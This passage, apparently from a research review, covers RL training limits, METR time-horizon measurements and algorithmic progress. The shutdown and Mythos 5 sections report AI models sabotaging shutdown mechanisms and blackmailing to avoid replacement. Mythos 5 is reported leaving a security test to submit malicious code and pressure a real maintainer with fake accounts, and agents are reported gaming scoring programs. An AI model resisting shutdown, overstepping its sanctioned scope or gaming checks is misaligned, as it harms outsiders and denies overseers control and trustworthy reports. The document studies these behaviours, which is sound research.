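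The number of attempts per problem is a promising candidate explanation. GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when every attempt fails. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1.6% in a group of 16 attempts and 39% in a group of 500. With small groups, training therefore mostly improves performance on problems the model can already solve fairly often, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues found. When they increased the group from 8 attempts to 32, pass@128 rose slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

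Another way to get a first success is to choose the problems more carefully. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base version. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on harder ones from one in 1,000 to one in 20, a group of 16 attempts at a harder problem will contain a success more than half the time.

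These proposals fit both sets of results, but they remain candidate explanations until somebody tests them. A direct test would start from Yue and colleagues' setup, add ProRL's changes one at a time, and measure pass@k after each on problems newer than the model. It would also need a large k, since a gain at 16 attempts could disappear at 1,000. Until then, Yue and colleagues' result is best read as describing fairly short training runs on open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They present it that way themselves, and suggest longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as ways past the limit.

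## Whether models resist being shut down

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing its task, and some researchers worry that it also teaches models to get around obstacles, including attempts to shut them down. In 2025, Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported that several models had interfered with a shutdown in a simple experiment. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that conflicting instructions explained the result. The experiments bear on whether models want to survive, whether they obey instructions and whether they are dangerous in use, and the evidence differs a good deal between these questions.

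### Palisade's test

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, gave each model a list of easy maths problems to solve on a computer it controlled by typing commands. After the third problem, a message warned that requesting the next one would shut the machine down. The model could make the request and let the machine shut down, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

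The team ran the test with and without a line in the prompt asking the model to allow itself to be shut down. The table combines the team's counts with those from the first announcement in May 2025, as reported in TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* and Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*.

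| Model | Interference in 100 runs, no instruction | Interference in 100 runs, told to allow shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 79 | 7 |
| codex-mini (OpenAI) | more than 12 | 12 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | more than 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 9 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus | 0 | 0 |

One sentence in the prompt removed most of o3's interference. Some readers objected that this sentence still left a conflict, because a model that allows the shutdown can't finish the problems it has also been asked to solve. The team therefore tried four clearer wordings, each telling the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task. OpenAI's models interfered less as the wording became clearer, but they often still interfered, and codex-mini's rate reached 47% under one of the four.

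That is about four times its rate under the vaguer instruction, but the two figures aren't comparable because the team had changed other parts of the setup in the meantime. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, had the largest effect. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's message, so the move should have reduced interference. Instead, interference increased, and the team could not explain why.

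### The reply from Google DeepMind

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built their own version of the test and confirmed that Palisade's original prompts produced strong resistance in it. They focused on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose written reasoning they could read.

When the prompt did not mention a shutdown, only 7% of Gemini's 1,000 runs went straight on to the request that would shut the machine down. The figure rose to 84% when the prompt warned of the shutdown and told the model to allow it, and to 100% when the prompt also made clear that this instruction took priority over all others. With that last wording, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

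The 7% compliance rate seems to contradict Palisade's finding that Gemini interfered in only 9 runs out of 100 because the two studies counted different behavior. Palisade counted only successful interference, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as noncompliance. A model that tried to hand in its answers early or save its work therefore failed their test but passed Palisade's.

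When Gemini was told to allow the shutdown but didn't comply at once, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. In 89% of these runs, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

Two further experiments tested for a survival drive more directly. In one, the prompt added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. In the other, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers, and the prompt contained no special rule about priority. All three models complied every time in both experiments. A model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist after the maths as during it, so this is good evidence against a strong survival drive, though it can't exclude a weak or rare one. Even if Gemini resisted in 0.3% of runs, a batch of 1,000 would show no cases about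 one time in 20.

The priority rule alone may not have produced the 100% compliance. The successful prompt also told the model to keep requesting problems after the warning, because Gemini sometimes stopped without requesting one, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer wordings in their own setup, and these worked less well than their prompt. Their prompt may have worked better because it explained how to comply, but they did not test that explanation separately.

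A small replication also leaves unclear which change to the prompts reduced interference with shutdown. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a participant's one-week project, ran o4-mini on Palisade's code 100 times with each set of prompts. The model interfered in about 15% of runs with Palisade's prompts and in none with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. The project used Palisade's measure, so DeepMind's stricter measure can't explain the difference. But the participant changed the system prompt, the user prompt and the framing of the questions all at once.

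Palisade itself measured 23.4% over 1,000 runs with the same model and prompts. In the first tests, o4-mini had interfered in only 1 of 100 runs, with an instruction that was less explicit but appeared in the user's message. For this model, the details of the setup mattered more than how firmly the prompt asked for compliance.

### Palisade's follow-up with thirteen models

Palisade later extended the test to 13 models, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Putting that instruction in the user's message cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task brought Grok 4 down to 67%. When the prompt put the shutdown above every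 other instruction, its rate fell to 2%.

These figures mostly support DeepMind's explanation, since a clear order of priority nearly eliminated the behaviour even in the most resistant model. However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported from Palisade's October 2025 update that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%, and that o3 still interfered. The instruction's position may explain the difference. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, and BlueDot notes that Palisade's paper, like the July post, found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt. If position is the cause, the instruction was less effective in the system prompt, where a developer would normally put it.

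Thorstad cites the DeepMind result as one reason for caution about Palisade's. It is a good reason for caution about the results for Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, whose resistance was hardest to remove.

### Motive, obedience and danger

In its July post, Palisade considered a survival drive as one possible explanation for models interfering with shutdown, and tested it in two ways. Changing "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced interference in o3 but not in the other models. Warning the model that the computer held its only copy, and that it would never run again if shut down, substantially increased interference in every model tested. Palisade found the second result hard to interpret because the models had probably recognised such an unlikely story as fiction.

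A reader of the post then reran the test with a prompt that described the task as a scoring exercise, in which the model would earn points for solving problems but, after a shutdown warning, only if the shutdown took place. Interference fell to at most 1 run in 100 for o3, o4-mini and codex-mini. When the reader added a warning much like Palisade's, that the model would never run again, the rate was still no more than 2 in 100. The reader had adjusted the wording by trial and error on o4-mini and codex-mini, but not on o3, which never interfered in either version. This suggests that the models were trying to complete the task as they interpreted it, and resisted shutdown only when the task seemed to require it.

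This explanation does not reassure everyone. One commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is doing what theorists have long predicted. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable model could decide to avoid shutdown afresh in every session without any lasting wish to survive. One of the two researchers replied that it matters a great deal whether the goal comes from the prompt or from the model itself, because a developer can override a goal from the prompt with a rule such as "shutdown always comes first". The commenter expected such rules to stop working as models get better at long tasks. The shutdown experiments cannot settle this because they all use one short task.

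There is also some evidence of resistance without a conflicting task. Another commenter pointed to a 2025 Anthropic study in which most models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid replacement, even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would pursue the same aims. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this study and one other, and rates self-preservation as only "weakly plausible". One reason it gives is that the blackmail scenario made a harmful act the model's only way to preserve its goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given.

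The evidence on obedience is stronger. Most people would understand "allow yourself to be shut down" as permission to leave the maths unfinished, yet several models disobeyed the instruction. The DeepMind experiments explain why and show that a better prompt can prevent the disobedience, but with the ordinary prompt, a model still sometimes does the opposite of what it is told. Rajamanoharan and Nanda call this accident risk: people can't foresee every conflict between their instructions, and a model may settle one in a harmful way that nobody intended.

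The test is weak evidence that the models are dangerous in use. Thorstad points out that it involved a single task in which the models could do no significant harm. Palisade's team also judged that the models of July 2025, though not necessarily later ones, posed no significant threat to human control because they could not yet make and carry out long plans.

### When the innocent explanation was not enough

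In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model went outside the test, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. This was separate from the incident that month in which models broke out of a test that OpenAI was running.

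Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so perhaps it had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise and would have stopped if it had known they were real. This innocent explanation is similar to the one for the shutdown results.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident from the point where the model was about to submit the code. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The AISI team first removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the model was on the real internet. They ran each version 25 times, with another program imitating the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed. In separate runs, they asked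 the model directly whether an attack would hurt a real person.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so missing information can't explain the behaviour. "Continued" includes preparing or attempting an attack as well as completing one, so not every run necessarily ended with malicious code submitted.

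An explicit instruction had much more effect than the facts did. When the team added a section headed "do not attack" to the 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. A direct order also mostly worked in the shutdown tests, but there the model had two conflicting instructions. No instruction had asked Mythos 5 to attack an outsider, yet it needed an explicit prohibition to avoid something it described as harmful when asked.

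Most of the other models in the replay had the same gap between what they said and what they did. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all often continued in situations where they said an attack would hurt a real person, though Opus 5.5 never did. The size of the gap depended partly on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the others.

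Järviniemi and colleagues suspect Mythos 5 of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying no. For example, it argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the team found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because that view was false and false conclusions tend to need bad arguments. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although it had learned nothing to support this, which is better evidence of motivated reasoning. Nothing in the replay suggests a wish to survive. The team thinks the motive was probably to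 complete the task, but describes its evidence as fairly indirect.

The replay starts from a moment when one of the original runs had already gone wrong, so its attack rate measures how hard the model was to stop rather than how often it would start attacking in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 original runs (21%), with internet access on and the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's public models switched off.

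Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each beginning with a record of failed attempts, to see how often the models would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six in 8% or fewer. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

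Anthropic's later models did much better in these exercises, with rates of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But they were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment than Mythos 5, which mentioned this in only 2% of runs. The AISI team therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models don't recognise as tests.

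## How fast AI agents improve at long software tasks

Palisade based its reassurance about the models of July 2025 on their weakness at long plans. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, has measured a related ability and found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete has doubled every few months for years. But in a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. Much of this conflict arises because the two studies defined success differently.

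### From task times to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Times of one hour and four hours, for example, give two hours instead of two and a half. If METR has no reliable times for a task, an expert usually estimates its length.

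AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a curve for the chance p of success on a task of length t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

The constant h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. The curve therefore predicts success rates of 91% on 15-minute tasks, 80% on tasks of about 70 minutes, and 30% on 48-hour tasks.

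Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't describe how long an agent works. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

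The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. In the 2025 paper, the horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every seven months since 2019.

### The estimates in 2026

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

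| Models included | Doubling time in days, 170 tasks | Doubling time in days, 228 tasks | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

The choice of starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than the change of tasks does. On the same tasks, a trend that starts in 2024 gives a doubling time less than half as long as one that starts in 2019. The later start may capture a real acceleration, but it also means fitting the trend to fewer models, so the result is more sensitive to errors in each one.

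The new tasks also had a noticeable effect. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lowering the early points and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

By May 2026, the best models were close to the limit of this larger set, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days (104–158) as of October.

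METR's next update came in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a revised set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information and gives a horizon of about a work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of a little over five hours a year earlier, so a 40-hour week would be three doublings in twelve months. Some of that rise could come from the new tasks, as some of GPT-5's did in January.

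The November update also tested models on work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The work-week figure therefore applies mainly to tasks whose results a program can check.

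### What moves the horizon

METR has few very long tasks and knows little about how long they take. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. This is one reason the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the interval's width to a nearly saturated benchmark.

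A few tasks can change one model's result considerably. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because it had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

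Because of the shape of the curve METR fits, failing easy tasks can make a model's horizon look longer. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it also falls more slowly among long tasks, where there are few data points to constrain it. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A mistake in METR's fitting program also inflated recent models' horizons by up to a fifth until METR corrected it.

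Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 to about a tenth. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both come from the same two-parameter curve. Some work requires a success rate far above 80%. To measure success at 99%, METR would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than its whole January set contains.

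Task lengths also depend on who is timed. METR's contractors have about five years' experience on average, but they don't know the projects they work on. In a small comparison, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. A 12-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take someone who knows the code an hour or two. For this reason, METR suggests thinking of the horizon as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in that time.

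METR also discards failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for these failures and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. Noise in the human times has the opposite effect, because the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, much as the highest scores of Flickr images in the rebuilt ImageNet test were partly due to chance. METR's rough correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR could not exclude a reduction of zero or 60%.

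None of ErnestScribbler's variations moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would change it. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, whose speed would make those tasks look too short and the growth too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

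### How much the critics change

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that the original set had only 14 tasks in that range. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable.

METR concedes much of this. Replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are expensive. In January, one of the main authors wrote for METR (2026) that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The paper was meant to measure the long-run slope.

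The growth rate over several years is much more reliable than any single estimate. There are more than 14 doublings between GPT-2's two seconds and the last figure of 12 hours, so if that last figure is wrong by a factor of two, the average doubling time changes by only about 7%. Over one year with three doublings, the same error could change the estimated doubling time from four months to three or six. The critics are therefore right to doubt comparisons between neighbouring models and claims of a recent acceleration, but METR's defence holds for the trend over several years.

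Ability may not grow steadily even if the time horizon doubles steadily. METR assumed that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated this relationship from the data. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but is close to linear elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

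Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But the leading models crossed the flat stretch between the release of GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, so the flat stretch may account for part of the fast growth since 2023. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the broader objection that no benchmark has units that stand for equal amounts of ability, unlike a thermometer, whose degrees stand for equal amounts of heat. This limits what anyone can infer from the shape of the curve, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what length of task an agent can handle.

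Horizon length varies greatly with the kind of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were roughly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

### The developer trial

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on large, mature projects that most of them had worked on for years. The developers supplied the tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When developers could use it, most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

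The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Summaries such as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* now present this slowdown alongside the growth in time horizons.

Randomising the tasks makes this good evidence about these developers and tools, but we can't learn much about programmers in general from 16 people. The setting was also hard for AI, because the developers knew their projects very well and so had less to gain from help, and because the projects had demanding standards that nobody had written down in full. The gap between belief and measurement probably extends beyond this study, which is a reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own speedup.

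At the time of the trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, meaning that, working alone, it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. It seems odd that such a model would slow anyone down.

### Code that passes tests and code fit to merge

METR tested one explanation in August 2025 by having an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects like those in the trial. The agent's code passed the maintainers' automatic tests in 38% of cases, but when METR reviewed the code by hand, none of it was ready to merge. Even changes that did the main job correctly lacked adequate tests, documentation or tidy formatting.

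Later evidence is similar but less stark. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, because the code was of poor quality or broke project conventions.

This explains why success on a benchmark can leave a developer with a lot of work. It doesn't fully explain the slowdown, since the agent in METR's check worked alone, while the developers in the trial worked with the AI and could ignore it. METR notes that converting a time horizon into a speedup would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves.

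Automatic scoring can also credit an agent with work it never did. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the agent had used a trick to satisfy the scoring program. METR reviews and rescores suspicious runs, so its published horizons don't count the cases it catches as successes.

Figures from inside the AI companies show how much agents' performance on tests can differ from their performance in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's own researchers use agents. Citing that study, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs models.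 If 46% at two to four hours means a 50% horizon of no more than four hours, METR's horizon of a work week is at least ten times as long.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the gap much higher, at 133 times. For 80% success, it compares a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes. But the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a different index of model ability, not measured by METR, so the tenfold gap is better supported. Some of that gap may also be unrelated to the agents' skill, because real requests can be vague or impossible, while METR designs its tasks to be clear and self-contained.

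### A second trial and its missing tasks

METR began a larger trial in late 2025, described it in February 2026, and listed the new data in a progress report that month (METR, 2026). The trial involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new recruits were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no effect, but the change from a slowdown in the first trial to a speedup in this one is consistent with better tools.

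METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were likely to be missing from the study. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI on half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have changed who applied.

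Withholding tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. If all the tasks are equally long, AI saves 25% of the time overall. But if the developer withholds every task that AI speeds up, the trial would show no saving, even though METR assigned the remaining tasks at random.

Developers had also begun to run several agents at once and do something else while they waited, which makes the hours spent on one task hard to define. METR decided to change the experiment's design. The 2025 result is still the cleaner measurement, but it applies to tools that are now more than a year and a half old.

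### From code changes to software releases

Researchers can also measure output instead of time, but the result depends on which output they count. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, and the number of proposed code changes per developer doubles. The developers may have done twice as much work, or they may have split the same work into smaller pieces. If the firm didn't later reverse a larger share of changes than before, that would be evidence against a large increase in broken code, but some of the changes could still be harmless and unnecessary.

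A count of finished releases could show a much smaller effect than a count of code changes, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the effort behind a release, and design, review, testing and coordination take up the rest. If coding becomes twice as fast and nothing else changes, the effort per release falls to 0.6 + 0.4/2, or 80% of what it was, and the same team can produce 25% more releases.

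Results that look contradictory can therefore both be true. An agent can pass tests on increasingly long tasks while its code still needs rework, a developer can submit twice as many changes while reviewers become the bottleneck, and a company can write far more code without shipping much more software. Whether AI speeds up software development depends on which outcome is measured.

METR's two trials both measured time, yet their results differ, so the choice of outcome doesn't explain all of the variation between results. The second trial used newer tools, and 47 of its 57 developers were new recruits. A fairly direct test would follow one group of developers using current tools and record their time, merged changes and releases.

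### Forecasts that use the trend

METR extended its own trend line to tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date of 2030. The January note still supports that date as a straight extrapolation but warns against reading much into horizons of months or years. Most month-long projects involve other people, unlike METR's tasks.

In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The seven-month doubling time implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March, when Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, she considered the forecast much too conservative. The work week reported in November is at the top of her range, and most of the error came from the doubling time she relied on.

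The trend can also temper a forecast. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then. But the measured doubling time had only shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135, so the author concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not much.

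The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has relied on the trend most heavily. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling METR's task set "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." In the group's forecasting model, each doubling can take more or less time than the last. METR points out that changing this setting, for which there is little data, can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

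By November 2026, the group's main evidence had changed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. Their methods include extrapolating researchers' self-reported speedup and the share of work Anthropic has automated. The simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model gives a median of February 2027.

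Lifland and colleagues' biggest single source was another METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a speedup from AI of 1.7 times, which is about 2 to the power 0.8. The same conversion turns METR's range into 1.2 to 2.4 times, while the median of February 2027 assumes 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4%.

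Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made mistakes. Other forecasters will have trouble checking the main input because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. By contrast, METR's task results are public, so outsiders could refit the time horizon and find out which parts of it are reliable.

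## Algorithmic progress and the compute thresholds in AI law

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If a new method needs 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach a loss that older methods reached with 5 × 10²⁰, that is a fivefold gain. The acceleration METR tried to measure at Anthropic consists partly of gains like this. These gains also matter to lawmakers, because several AI laws apply to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, and the models that can be trained with that amount become more capable each year.

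In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed known innovations from a small modern model and found that these accounted for an efficiency gain of less than 10 times. The total was still under 100 times after they added published estimates for innovations they had not tested.

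### Removing innovations one at a time

The test model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each innovation, Gundlach and colleagues put back the older method, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

Most of the gains were small. Among changes to the transformer itself, the largest gain was 1.87 times, from rescaling signals before each layer's main operation instead of after it. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44 times, a newer activation function 1.17 times, and newer learning-rate schedules less than 1.05 times. Papers that introduce an innovation generally report larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others, and the pattern is similar for optimizers.

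The gains also don't multiply. Undoing four of the changes separately implies a combined gain of 3.55 times, but undoing all four at once gave only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. However, the 1.33 comes from curves fitted across model sizes, and individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. The shortfall is clearer for the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9 by the fitted curves and 5.9 by individual runs.

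Gundlach and colleagues multiplied 7.9 by rough estimates from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their parameters for each token), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Why the gain depends on scale

All of those measurements come from very small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted the best losses for each design with

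L = 1.9 + A/C^a,

where 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The exponent a was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for transformers built to the original 2017 recipe and 0.093 for modern ones.

The difference between 0.067 and 0.089 looks slight, but it means that the transformer's advantage has no single value. Suppose a transformer trains with compute C. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs f(C) times as much compute to match it, where

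f(C) = (A_LSTM/A_transformer)^(1/a_LSTM) × C^(a_transformer/a_LSTM − 1).

If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and f would be constant. With the fitted exponents, the power is about 0.33, so the advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The fitted constants give these values for the 2017 transformer.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOPs) | Compute an LSTM would need to match it |
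|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | about 14 times as much |
| 10¹⁸ | about 60 times as much |
| 10²⁰ | about 280 times as much |
| 10²² | about 1,300 times as much |

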